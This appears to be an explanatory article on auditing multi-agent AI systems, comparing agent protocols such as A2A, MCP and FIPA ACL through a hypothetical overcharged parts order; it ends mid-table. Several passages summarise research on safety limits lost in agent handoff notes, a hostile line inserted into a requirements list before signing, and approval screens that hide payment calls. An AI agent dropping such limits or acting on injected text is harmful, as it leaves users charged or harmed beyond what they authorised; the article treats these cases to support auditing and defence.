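# Standard communication protocols for AI agents and the auditing of multi-agent systems

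## What it takes to audit several AI agents working together

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions with limited human direction. It might search a database, place an order or hand part of the job to another agent. Several agents that affect one another's work form a multi-agent system, whether one organisation runs them all or many do. The agents need an agreed way to exchange requests and results, but for a long time most had none. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) found that most frameworks built agents directly into the system, with no defined standard for how they interact. Developers can now choose among several published protocols, including A2A, which carries messages between agents, and MCP, which connects agents to tools and data. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) compared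 nine protocols and concluded that no universally accepted standard had emerged.

Auditing a multi-agent system means establishing afterwards what the agents did, whether they followed the rules, and who is responsible for the result. This is hard even within one company, and harder when the agents belong to several, because each company usually holds only its own part of the evidence.

### A disputed order

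In a hypothetical case, a user tells company A's assistant to buy ten parts for at most €500 in total. The assistant passes the job to company B's purchasing agent but writes "up to €500 each" in its message. B's agent finds parts at €500 each, orders ten, and has company C's payment tool charge the user €5,000. The user disputes the charge.

The exchange between A's assistant and B's agent has several layers. The message format fixes the structure of a single message, with fields for the sender, recipient, order number and content. The content, here the text concerning ten parts at up to €500 each, is the payload. The interaction protocol determines which messages may follow which, and who may send them. It might allow B's agent to answer an order with an acceptance, a refusal or a question, and forbid an invoice before an acceptance. Underneath, the transport moves the bytes between machines,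 on the internet usually by HTTP over TCP.

People often use "protocol" to mean the format and the interaction rules together. Sander and colleagues also include the meaning of the messages, which is where the disputed order went wrong. A's message broke no rule of format, sequence or transport, but a free-text field can hold either "€500 in total" or "€500 each".

The three companies' logs would look something like this.

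| Company | What its log holds | How it looks on its own |
|---|---|---|
| A | An order to B for ten parts at up to €500 each, and perhaps the user's original request | Wrong, if A kept the user's words and someone compares the two |
| B | A's order, a purchase of ten parts at €500 each, a payment request for €5,000 | Correct: each part is within the limit and the sum adds up |
| C | B's payment request for €5,000 and a charge of €5,000 | Correct: the amounts match |

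An auditor who visits only B and C finds nothing wrong at either. A common protocol would give all three companies the same fields and message sequence, and perhaps a shared order number. How much of this problem would that solve?

A safety condition can be lost when one agent hands work to another. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model review office tasks and identify a condition that blocked each one, such as a missing approval. A second model then had to act on a handoff note without seeing the underlying policy. When the note carried the condition in full, the second model never took a forbidden action. After several simulated rounds of compression, 97.2% of the notes had lost or weakened the condition, and the second model took a forbidden action in 31.9% of runs. In at least 65% of runs, therefore, a damaged note still led to an acceptable action,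 and anyone who checked only outcomes would have missed the damage. The tasks were synthetic and the baseline instructions treated the note as authoritative, so these are not failure rates for real companies. The results do show the mechanism that *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls constraint drift, in which safety-critical limits lose their force as agents summarise, delegate and act.

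Human approval may not catch it either. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) describe an approval screen that shows one agent's general intention but hides the payment call another agent will make. The scenario comes from a threat list they drew up with AI help, not from a recorded incident, but it fits the order well, since a user who sees "Buy ten parts?" will press yes without seeing the payment call.

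### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people tend to use interchangeably. Accountability, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability means that the system produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is reconstructing events from that evidence. In the disputed order, auditing starts when the user complains, but the companies determined the system's auditability months earlier, when they decided what to log.

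Other definitions of accountability are weaker or stronger. One glossary definition from NIST, the US standards institute, requires only that an entity's actions can be traced uniquely to that entity. C meets this once it can show that the payment request came from B's agent. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also requires that somebody can question the actors and that consequences are possible. The user with a €5,000 bill presumably wants that too, but it has to come from contracts and courts because logs cannot provide it. Nian and colleagues' definition requires only that responsibility can be assigned, which is the most that technical evidence can support.

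The evidence consists of audit records, each a stored description of one event. The ordered set of records for a piece of work is its audit trail. According to NIST's *Security Audit Trail* entry, such a trail should help an auditor trace from the original transaction forward to later records and from those records back. The auditor can trace C's charge back as far as A's message, but whether the trail continues to the user's request depends on A.

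Most companies that run agents already collect data about them, but they use it to monitor performance, such as whether the service is up, how long calls take and how many tasks finish. A monitoring dashboard would show the disputed order as a success, since the task finished and every call returned without error. As *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, completion rates do not show whether an agent behaved safely. An operator also has to find out why an agent took an action and which input caused it, and that depends on what the surrounding code recorded at the time.

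Modern tracing tools record prompts and tool calls in detail, but detailed monitoring is not enough for an audit. Nian and colleagues point out that a monitoring dashboard can still omit approvals, callers' identities and any protection against tampering. A vendor could add those. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) makes a stronger argument, which is that tracing records which step caused which, and this does not establish whose authority the agent was using. Suppose one agent works for two people at once, and its log lists six reads and writes across three office tools. If no entry names the person whose authority the agent was using, the log fits many different divisions of the six actions between the two people. No later analysis can pick the right one, even though the agent had permission for every step and logged every step correctly.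 (The paper's own example does not quite work, because the two divisions it proposes are the same, but any two that differ would make the point.)

*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) limits auditing to declared observables, meaning the actions, messages and labels that an agent emits, and excludes its hidden reasoning. This limit matters little for the order, because the auditor can compare the user's request with A's message without knowing why A's model produced the word "each".

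### The audit verdict and its five conditions

Nian and colleagues write the result of a defensible audit as a list of five items:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action under audit and $c$ is its context. The verdict itself, $\nu$, is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy. The symbol $r$ is the responsible component or chain of components, and $\sigma$ is whatever guarantees that nobody has altered the record. For the disputed order, $s$ is the €5,000 charge and $c$ is the surrounding purchase, including any retries and approvals. Under the policy "no more than €500 in total", $\nu$ is "violate". The chain $r$ runs from C's payment tool through B's agent and A's assistant to the user, who is the principal (the person the agents act for). If the companies' logs are ordinary editable files, $\sigma$ is empty.

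Each item needs its own condition to hold.

| Condition | Item | What the record must allow | A failure in the disputed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | $s$ | Reconstructing each action that matters to policy | C logs that it made a charge, but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | $c$ | Seeing the phases around the action, such as retries, approvals and handoffs | C refuses a first payment request, B's agent retries, and B logs only the success |
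| Policy checkability | $\nu$ | Deciding mechanically whether the action kept a rule | No log holds the user's limit on the total |
| Responsibility attribution | $r$ | Following the chain from the executor back to the principal | The records do not identify the agent that wrote "each" |
| Evidence integrity | $\sigma$ | Detecting changes to the record | A can edit its log after the complaint |

The conditions have measures that are stricter than a count of log entries. For recoverability, one score is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and another is the share of necessary fields recorded for those actions. If C logs every charge but never the amount or the payer, it scores 100% on the first and close to zero on the second. For checkability, the answer can be "comply", "violate" or "undecidable", and a single missing field can be enough to make it undecidable. An execution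 counts as auditable when all the required scores reach thresholds that the operator sets, but Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set them.

They also claim that each condition can fail while the others hold. This is their reason for having five conditions rather than fewer. Yet they write elsewhere in the paper that the five "are not independent", and their examples of separate failure cover every condition except action recoverability.

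The disputed order shows how responsibility attribution, lifecycle coverage and policy checkability can each fail alone. Suppose the three companies file their records under one order number, and the records show a €5,000 charge against a €500 limit, but A runs a dozen agents under one shared account. The violation is clear, but nobody can tell which agent caused it, so responsibility attribution fails. Lifecycle coverage fails if B leaves a retry out of its records, even if no rule forbids the retry. Policy checkability fails if every action is on file but the user's limit is not.

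Action recoverability is harder to separate from the other properties. Suppose C records the charge and the approval but omits the amount. Recoverability fails, but an auditor can still check the rule "no charge without approval". The rule the user cares about depends on the amount, so the auditor cannot check it. If C records no charge at all, nobody can trace responsibility for it, so attribution fails too. By contrast, if A rewrites its log, evidence integrity fails, but the scores on the other four properties may not change, because they measure what the record contains, not whether it is true. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that such a record satisfies the other four "in appearance".

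The claim holds for scores, because a good score on one condition is no evidence of a good score on another. A vendor that advertises "complete logging" may therefore still score poorly on other conditions. The claim fails for verdicts, because failures in recoverability and integrity affect the other conditions too. A company with a limited budget should probably fix those failures first.

A larger difficulty is that the framework requires one record and one stated policy, while the disputed order has three records and at least two policies. B's agent complied with the order it received, but the purchase violated the user's limit. Somebody has to decide which policy applies before $\nu$ is meaningful, and somebody has to combine the three records. Nian and colleagues list reaching a joint verdict from partial records as an open problem. They also consider only rules that a machine can check.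 "At most €500 in total" is such a rule once it is entered in a field as a number, but A's assistant failed to enter it correctly.

The framework is best read as a good checklist. Nian and colleagues rate eleven earlier works against it and find that none covers all five conditions, though the ratings are their own. They have not yet fully audited a deployed system, their supporting experiments all use tools they built themselves, and they offer no formal proof that the five conditions are enough.

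### Hashes and signatures

Evidence integrity depends largely on two cryptographic tools. The first, a cryptographic hash function, turns data of any length into a fixed-length value, which NIST's *Cryptographic hash function* entry likens to a fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same value, or work back from a value to an input that produces it. An auditor who holds the hash of A's message from the day of the order can detect whether A later changed "each" to "in total", but cannot tell from the hash who wrote the message.

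To create a digital signature, the sender's software hashes the message and computes the signature from the hash using a private key that only the sender holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* overview, this check gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) adds that the recipient can use the signature as evidence before a third party, so the signer cannot easily disown it later. These assurances depend on the private key staying secret.

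Neither tool shows whether the message was right. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on synthetic tasks. One agent read a user's request and listed its requirements, a program signed the list, and other agents worked from it. When an attacker changed the list in transit, unsigned lists led to violations 79.2% of the time and signed lists never did. The experimenters then inserted a single hostile line before the list was signed. The share of runs that ended in a violation rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with one model, Qwen3-8B, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with another, gemma-4-12b. In every one of those violations, the list was validly signed but already wrong. The lower figure for each model comes from runs without the hostile line, so violations occurred even without an attack. Both models are small, and larger ones may misread less.

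The problem with A's assistant also arose without an attacker. If A had signed its message, the signature on "up to €500 each" would have passed every check, and B and C would have acted just as they did. The signature would only have given the user proof that the words came from A.

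## Choosing a protocol: what current message formats carry

Hashes and signatures protect only what the companies recorded, and the protocol they use partly determines what they can record. For the disputed order, A2A would suit the handoff from A's assistant to B's agent, and MCP would suit B's call to C's payment tool.

### How A2A works

Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 and handed it that June to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects (Rijo, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, 2026). Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. By November 2026 the stable version was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was a release candidate.

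The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes exchanges between a client, which requests work, and a server, which does it. In the order, A's assistant is the client and B's agent is the server. The exchange uses five kinds of object.

| Object | What it holds | In the disputed order |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Card | A server's name, provider, skills, addresses and login requirements | B's description of its purchasing agent |
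| Message | One communication between client and server, with an ID, a role and content | A's request for ten parts |
| Part | One piece of a message's or artifact's content: text, a file, a link to a file, or structured data | The text "up to €500 each" |
| Task | A unit of work, with an ID, a current state and sometimes its past messages | The purchase |
| Artifact | An output of the task | The order confirmation |

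A's assistant first fetches B's Agent Card, usually from a standard address on B's website. The card lists the connections B supports (A2A runs over JSON-RPC, gRPC or plain HTTP) and how a client must log in. B may also sign the card so A can detect a forgery. A's assistant then logs in and sends its message.

B's agent can respond by creating a task, which A can look up later by its ID, or by sending a single message. The specification intends single messages for simple interactions but leaves the choice to the server. If B's agent answered a purchase request with a single message, A would have no task to look up afterwards.

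A task normally begins as "submitted" and moves to "working". It ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". It pauses as "input required" when the agent needs more information, or as "auth required" when the agent needs a credential or somebody's approval. B's agent could have used "input required" to ask whether the €500 limit applied to each part or to the whole order. But A's message looked clear, so the agent had no reason to ask, and the task would have gone from "working" to "completed" like any successful purchase.

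B's server generates the task ID, and A cannot choose it. A context ID groups related tasks and messages, such as a purchase and a later return. The server usually generates the context ID too, although it may accept one from the client. Both IDs belong to the exchange between A and B, and A2A does not carry them into B's call to C's payment tool. An auditor can use them to match C's charge with A's request only if B copies them into that call.

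A can follow a task by asking for its state repeatedly, by keeping a stream of updates open, or by giving B a web address for notifications. B must send stream events in the order they happened. If A loses its connection, it can still miss status messages, and the task's stored history may not include them, because B chooses which messages to keep. Under the specification, A must not rely on a complete history unless A and B have separately agreed on one.

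The task itself may also be gone. Servers can delete finished tasks, and the specification advises them to give the same "not found" answer for a missing task as for one the caller isn't allowed to see. An auditor who uses A's login and gets that answer cannot tell whether the task is missing or hidden from A. Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0* that the default task store keeps tasks in memory, so a restart erases them unless the operator has connected a database.

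Companies can add their own fields, such as a spending limit, through extensions. Each extension has a web-style address as its name, B's card lists the ones B supports, and a message's metadata can carry the extra data. B can require its clients to support an extension, but the rules give A no way to require the same of B. If A requests an extension that B's agent does not support, the agent should ignore it and carry on. A spending limit could therefore be lost without an error, so A has to check B's card first.

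### The order as an A2A message

In A2A version 1.0, the request from A's assistant might look like this:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "a-0417",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Buy ten parts, up to €500 each." }
    ]
  }
}
```

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for every A2A field, lists only the message ID, the role and the parts as required, so a message with just these three is complete and valid.

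| Fact about the order | In the message? | Where else an auditor might find it |
|---|---|---|
| What A's assistant asked for | Yes, as text | – |
| Which message this is | Yes, in the message ID | – |
| Whether client or server sent it | Yes, in the role | – |
| Which company or agent sent it | No | B's login records, because credentials travel in the HTTP headers |
| When A sent it | No | Server logs, or roughly from the task's status, which can hold a timestamp |
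| On whose behalf A was acting | No | A's own records |
| The user's limit of €500 in total | No | A's own records, if A kept the user's words |

The role field is easy to misread. "ROLE_USER" means that the client sent the message to the server, and here the client was A's assistant. An auditor new to A2A might think the user wrote the message and conclude that the user had authorised €500 per part.

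A's assistant could have sent the limit as structured data, in a part containing `{"quantity": 10, "maxTotal": 500, "currency": "EUR"}`. A program at B could then compare the limit with the price before paying. But A2A does not define `maxTotal`, so A and B would have to agree on the name and its meaning. Two attempts at this problem are FIPA ACL, an older language for agent messages, and Agora, in which agents agree on formats between themselves. Even with an agreed field, A's assistant could have entered the wrong number.

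The "auth required" state offers another chance to catch the mistake. An agent that needs approval moves the task into this state and explains what it needs. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stops because restarting a payments service in production requires approval. B's agent could have stopped in the same way before the €5,000 payment, and A's assistant could have asked the user. If A's assistant had been working for another agent, it could have paused its own task and passed the request to that agent.

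There are two weaknesses here. First, the specification does not define when an agent must pause, and B's agent treated the purchase as within the limit. Second, approvals normally reach the agent outside A2A, and according to the specification, the client may not know when this happens. A's log could show a pause and then a completed purchase, with no record of who approved it.

The record can also depend on the connection. Corti, a vendor that offers agents over A2A, reports the states "rejected" and "auth required" only over JSON-RPC, according to its documentation. Over plain HTTP, it reports both as "failed", with an explanation in the status message. This seems to conflict with the A2A specification, which requires equivalent behaviour across connections. An auditor who searched Corti's HTTP records for "auth required" would find no approval requests.

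### What private internals cost an auditor

One of A2A's guiding principles is "opaque execution", meaning agents can work together without revealing their plans, memory or tools. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, says the client gets an agent card, a task ID and the states the task passes through.

There are good commercial reasons for this. B can work with A without showing A its suppliers, its prompts or the prices it charges other customers, and it can replace the model behind its agent without any change at A. A protocol that required companies to disclose such details would probably attract few of them.

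The drawback is that A's records don't show how B's agent did the work. They would contain A's request, the task's change from "working" to "completed", and a confirmation, but not which suppliers B's agent compared, or that C refused a first payment and B's agent tried again. The Agent Card gives a version number for the agent but has no field for the model it runs on. Lifecycle coverage, one of the five audit conditions, therefore depends on B's own logs.

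This matters little in the disputed order, because the mistake is visible in A's message. But if A had correctly written "€500 in total" and B's agent had still spent €5,000, A's log would show a correct request and a wrong purchase, with nothing in between to explain the error.

The principle limits what agents must show each other. B can still keep detailed logs and open them to an auditor, but A2A does not require it to. The A2A Protocol specification only recommends that agents provide audit trails for sensitive operations, using the word "should". It also recommends that agents log as little personal data as possible and let users request deletion of their data. If A wants access to B's internal records after a dispute, it needs a contract that grants that right.

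### MCP: calls from an agent to a tool

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024. An MCP server offers an agent tools to call, data to read and ready-made prompts. Each tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable description of the inputs it accepts. C's payment tool can require an amount and a currency, so B's request would contain the number 5,000 in a named field, which makes the charge easier to check than A's free text. The request would still omit the user's limit unless C's schema had a field for it and B filled it in.

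The newest specification, dated 28 July 2026, removes sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In earlier versions, a server could give a client a session ID, which an auditor could use to link a series of calls. Now each request is self-contained and includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. Clients and servers should also identify themselves each time, but they don't have to. If a server needs to remember something between calls, it issues a reference that the client passes back as an ordinary input.

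This makes a single request easier for an auditor to understand in isolation, but leaves no session ID to group B's calls. The new specification documents how to carry trace identifiers from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for monitoring data, in a request's metadata. Those identifiers can group the calls if B's software fills them in. MCP's own logging feature is being phased out, and the suggested replacements are OpenTelemetry or the program's ordinary error output.

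Another change requires B's software to resend a request under a new ID if the connection breaks while C is responding. C may already have charged the user by then. Both logs would show two requests with different IDs, but neither would show that they were for the same purchase unless B put an order number in the inputs. C's tool would also need that number to avoid charging twice.

Requests over HTTP must now also name the method and the tool in their headers, so a gateway (a server that all the messages pass through) can record which tool an agent called without opening the message body. When a server needs more information, it now returns an "input required" result, and the client repeats its request with the answer attached. If C asked for confirmation of a €5,000 charge, the second request would contain both the amount and the answer.

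The official Model Context Protocol blog confirms that this specification has been released. But features marked for removal will stay for at least twelve months, and many tools will run older versions, so auditors will see records both with and without sessions for some time.

### ANP, ERC-8004 and the end of ACP

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, describe the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) as a way to route messages between agents without a central registry. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, and the holder can prove control of it with a cryptographic key. ANP could help A confirm that it had reached B's agent even if the two companies shared no directory. They find no audit features in ANP, so logging is up to whoever runs the software.

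ERC-8004 is an August 2025 draft standard for Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared ledger that is very hard to alter). It defines three registries: one for agents' identities, one for ratings from those who have dealt with them, and one for the results of independent checks on their work. A could look up B's ratings before placing the order, and somebody could leave a bad rating afterwards. The order itself would travel over another protocol, so an auditor would get a reliable history of registrations and ratings but no record of what A asked B to buy.

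IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) merged into A2A in August 2025. By March 2026, *A2A Protocol Technical Update* (2026) listed ACP among the frameworks that had integrated A2A, and Rijo lists BeeAI, IBM's agent framework, as supporting A2A. A new project has no reason to choose ACP, though it still appears in old records and protocol comparisons.

### A gap analysis of the five protocols

In June 2026, Kang and Diponegoro assessed all five protocols against six features that a self-governing group of agents would need: membership rules, deliberation (structured debate), voting, preservation of minority views, escalation to a human, and an audit record for replaying decisions. A protocol scores two points for each feature it fully supports, one if it meets only part of the feature's definition, and none if it lacks the feature.

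| Protocol | Membership | Deliberation | Voting | Dissent | Human escalation | Audit | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | 1 |
| A2A | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 1 |
| ACP | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 2 |
| ANP | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 0 |
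| ERC-8004 | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | 2 |

No protocol fully supports any of the six capabilities. The A2A specification confirms the ratings for deliberation, voting and dissent, since its eleven operations cover only messages, tasks, notifications and Agent Cards. Those three capabilities matter little for a purchase, which doesn't require a vote. Human escalation and audit do matter, and the ratings for both are open to challenge.

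The A2A specification lets an agent pass a request for authorisation to the client through the "auth required" state, and it gives human approval before a destructive action as an example of when an agent may need this. Kang and Diponegoro are therefore wrong to state that A2A has "no protocol mechanism for escalating to human authority". Their definition requires conditions as well as a mechanism, and A2A sets no conditions, so the rating on their scale should be "partial". The "input required" state is weaker evidence, because another program can supply the input.

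The audit column has a different problem, which is that it holds A2A to a stricter standard than MCP. The definition requires a log that reveals tampering and allows an exact replay of the decision. Neither protocol provides these, but MCP gets "partial" because it has sessions and its tools return structured results. By that standard, A2A deserves "partial" too, because it has tasks with IDs, states and stored messages, and an optional Traceability extension adds correlation identifiers, which help match records of the same work. MCP has since dropped sessions, a change the paper could not have considered because it assessed an earlier version.

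The paper acknowledges that ERC-8004 gets its "partial" rating from the underlying blockchain. This partial support covers registry entries and would not help anyone replay the disputed order.

ACP's rating for deliberation is based on message types such as "propose", "accept", "reject" and "counter". The paper cites IBM's code repository as a whole, without pointing to a passage that defines them. These types are typical of FIPA ACL, and IBM's protocol probably never had them, so this rating should carry little weight.

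If A2A were rated "partial" for both escalation and audit, it would score 3 out of 12, the highest of the five, so the ranking is fragile. The more useful finding is that, under either scoring, none of these protocols produces a tamper-evident record of the work agents do for one another.

Kang and Diponegoro conclude that governance needs a new layer above the existing protocols. But they accept that A2A extensions could in theory supply all six features, and note that nobody has written such an extension. For auditing, at least, companies can start with extensions and agreements on top of A2A.

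### Adoption and governance

Google's April 2025 announcement of A2A cited more than 50 technology partners. *A2A Protocol Technical Update* put the number of supporting organisations at more than 150 in March 2026, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) still gave "over 150" that August. The August announcement also claims that A2A is used in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, and that Google Cloud, Amazon and Microsoft have built in support for it. These are the project's own claims, and an organisation can support a standard without using it much.

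In November 2026, a picture caption in Rijo's article stated that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. The caption does not name the firms or explain the count, so it is weak evidence of how widely companies use the protocol. Rijo also reports that the reference agents of IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body, use MCP as their main route and A2A for conversational queries. Kang and Diponegoro cite more than 1,000 community integrations for MCP, but a count of integrations is not comparable with a count of supporting organisations, so the two numbers do not show which protocol carries more work.

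On 27 August 2026, the A2A project announced that it had joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP. Shared governance makes it harder for one vendor to change either protocol to suit itself. It does not prevent disruptive changes, but Ghumare notes that people debate them in public meetings.

Such changes affect old records. Version 1.0 of A2A broke every program that read version 0.3 messages. It renamed the state "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING", for example, and removed the label that marked a part as text or a file. The JavaScript software kit reached version 1.0 only in July 2026, four months after the specification, so companies will run both versions for a while. Clients normally send the version number in an HTTP header, so a company that stores only message bodies will lose it. An auditor may then have to work out the version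 from the structure of each message.

### Which protocol to use for each link

MCP is the natural choice for calls from an agent to a tool, because tools can require amounts and identifiers in named fields. B should put the order number in the call's inputs, fill in the trace identifiers and keep both the request and the result. Payment may need another protocol because, as Ghumare points out, payment authorisation is separate from A2A.

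When one firm controls both agents, it can log what happens inside them, so it gains little from a protocol designed to keep their internals private. If both agents run on the same framework, the framework's own calls with a shared trace identifier will usually preserve more detail with less work. A2A makes sense when different teams use different frameworks, or when an agent may later serve outside customers. The hosting platform can also supply some of the records. Amazon's AgentCore, for instance, includes access control and an audit log.

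A2A is the practical choice for communication between firms, mainly because the large cloud providers and many frameworks already support it. ANP or ERC-8004 might help when a company has to deal with an agent it knows nothing about, but neither replaces an agreement about records.

The contract between A and B should require several things that A2A leaves optional. B should create a task for every purchase and keep its full history for a fixed period. Messages should carry spending limits in structured data fields whose meaning both companies have agreed on. B's agent should pause for approval of any payment above a set amount, and B should record who approved it. With a threshold of €1,000, B's agent would have had to stop before the €5,000 payment even though A's message was wrong. That would have saved the user's money only if the approval request reached the user and stated the full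 sum.

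## Writing messages whose meaning an outsider can check

An approval threshold can stop a bad payment without anyone interpreting the messages, but an auditor has to interpret them. A standard format gives little help because it fixes the fields and leaves the content of the payload open. "Buy ten parts, up to €500 each" and "Get the usual parts and don't overspend" are both valid A2A messages, but nobody could tell from a log whether B's agent had obeyed the second.

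*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) rates 18 protocols on three features that help agents agree on meaning: ways to ask for clarification, to keep a shared context, and to verify that an action fits the request. By its ratings, MCP has none of these features, and only two protocols fully support all three. A2A gets full marks for clarification and context and a partial mark for verification. The clarification mark looks too high, since the survey also states that A2A does not specify how agents should negotiate the meaning of an ambiguous request.

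Asking for clarification would not have prevented the error in the disputed order, because A's message had only one reading, which was wrong. The survey's example, "Book a flight to Springfield", is ambiguous, so an attentive agent would ask which Springfield.

### Messages as acts: KQML and FIPA ACL

In the 1990s, researchers working on this problem borrowed from speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats speaking as a kind of action. For example, someone who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying it. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, started each message with a label for the act, such as "tell" for passing on a fact. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, then produced its own agent communication language, FIPA ACL. Its 2002 library defines 22 acts, including request, inform, propose, agree and refuse.

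In FIPA ACL, A's order might look like this:

```
(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name a-assistant)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name b-purchasing))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name b-purchasing)
      (buy part 10 (max-price 500))))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology parts-market
  :reply-with order0417)
```

An auditor can see that this is a request, not a report or a question, and can find B's answer by the value in `reply-with`. Whether `max-price` is the limit for one part or for ten depends on `parts-market`, the shared vocabulary (or ontology) that the message names. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) criticises the ontology field as merely a label, because FIPA ACL gave agents with different vocabularies no way to reconcile them.

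One of the standard's examples is ambiguous in the same way as `max-price`. In FIPA (2002), one agent invites another to offer a price for 50 boxes of plums, on condition that "price plum" is below 10. Nothing in the message shows whether 10 is the limit for one box or for all 50.

### How FIPA defines "inform"

Labels are only half of FIPA ACL. The standard also gives each act a formal definition, and any agent that uses the act must follow it. An agent that sends "inform" must believe the statement, must intend the receiver to believe it too, and must not already think that the receiver knows whether it is true. FIPA writes this as follows, for a sender $i$, a receiver $j$ and a statement $\varphi$:

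$$
\begin{aligned}
&\langle i, \text{inform}(j, \varphi)\rangle\\
&\text{FP: } B_i\varphi \wedge \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi \vee \mathit{Uif}_j\varphi)\\
&\text{RE: } B_j\varphi
\end{aligned}
$$

FP is the precondition for sending the message, and RE is the effect the sender wants. $B_i\varphi$ means that $i$ believes $\varphi$. $\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi$ means that $j$ believes either $\varphi$ or its negation, and $\mathit{Uif}_j\varphi$ means that $j$ leans toward one of them without being sure.

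Suppose B's agent informs A's assistant that the parts have shipped. The message complies with the standard if the agent believes this, even if the parts never left the warehouse, and breaks the standard if the agent believes otherwise, even if the parts have shipped. An auditor can check the warehouse, but compliance depends on the agent's belief, which the auditor cannot check.

FIPA defines "agree" as informing the other agent that the sender intends to do something, rather than promising to do it. If B agrees to buy the parts and never buys them, it has broken no rule of the language as long as its agent had the intention when it sent the message. Wooldridge pointed out in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999) that neither KQML nor FIPA ACL had an act that commits the sender to a course of action.

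### The verifiability objection

In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Wooldridge (1998) called a definition of messages verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it. FIPA's definitions fail this test because they refer to beliefs and intentions of a kind that nobody knew how to attribute to a program, as Wooldridge explained a year later.

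Singh raised a similar objection in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*. When different people build agents in different ways, there is no uniform method for determining what the agents believe or intend. One program may store a list named "beliefs" while another has no such list, and two programs with identical lists can still behave differently. No test could therefore disprove a vendor's claim that its agent is compliant.

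The difficulty remains with language models. B could ask its model whether it believed that the parts had shipped, but nobody could check whether that answer was sincere either. Recent proposals still use belief-based definitions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes FIPA-style labels for language-model agents and defines "inform" as "Sender believes φ is true". *μACP* (2026), a formal language with only four message types, also requires the sender of a "tell" message to believe its content.

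Wooldridge proposed fixing this by replacing belief with knowledge, which he defined by the states a program can be in. A program's state is its position in the code and the contents of its memory. The program knows $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true at every point where its state is the same as it is now. For example, a program that reads a warehouse sensor knows that the parts have shipped if it can never be in its current state while they are still on the shelf. Someone can then try to prove from an agent's code that it follows the language.

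That makes conformance checkable in principle, but only by someone who has the code of the whole system. B doesn't have to show A its code, and a proof about B's agent would also have to cover the language model inside it, which seems infeasible. The fix is more useful to a developer testing their own small agents than to an outsider with a log.

### Commitments instead of beliefs

Singh's alternative was to define messages by the commitments they create. As *The Civilization Framework* (2026) describes it, this moved meaning from private belief to public social commitment. A commitment has four parts:

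$$C(\text{debtor}, \text{creditor}, \text{condition}, \text{result})$$

The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition is met. If B offers to ship within two days of payment, the offer creates the commitment C(B, A, A pays, B ships within two days). Several events can then change the commitment's status.

| Event | Meaning | In B's shipping offer |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor takes on the commitment, usually by sending a message | B sends the offer |
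| Detach | The condition comes true, so the debtor now owes the result outright | A pays |
| Discharge | The result comes about | B ships the next day |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | B withdraws the offer before A pays |
| Release | The creditor lets the debtor off | A tells B not to ship |
| Violate | The debtor owes the result outright and fails to bring it about | Three days after payment, B has not shipped |

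An observer can check all of these against messages, payments and delivery notes without knowing anything about the inside of B's agent.

FIPA's labels can stay, but their definitions change. "Agree" now commits the sender to do the action, and "inform" commits the sender to the truth of the statement. If B's agent informs A that the parts have shipped when they have not, B has broken its commitment, whatever its agent believed.

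Someone still has to check whether the statement was true. *PCM* (2026) proposes that messages carry evidence for their claims. Its example is an agent that asks another to refund $120 on order 81. A signature proves who sent the request, but not that the sender's claims are true. Under PCM, the agent's tool calls go through a signing service that the agent cannot control, and each message includes the log records that support its claims. The meaning of a record can still be unclear because the agent names its own calls. A call named "customer_approved" may prove only that the agent chose that name.

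### The disputed order as commitments

Three commitments cover most of the disputed order.

| Commitment | What created it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
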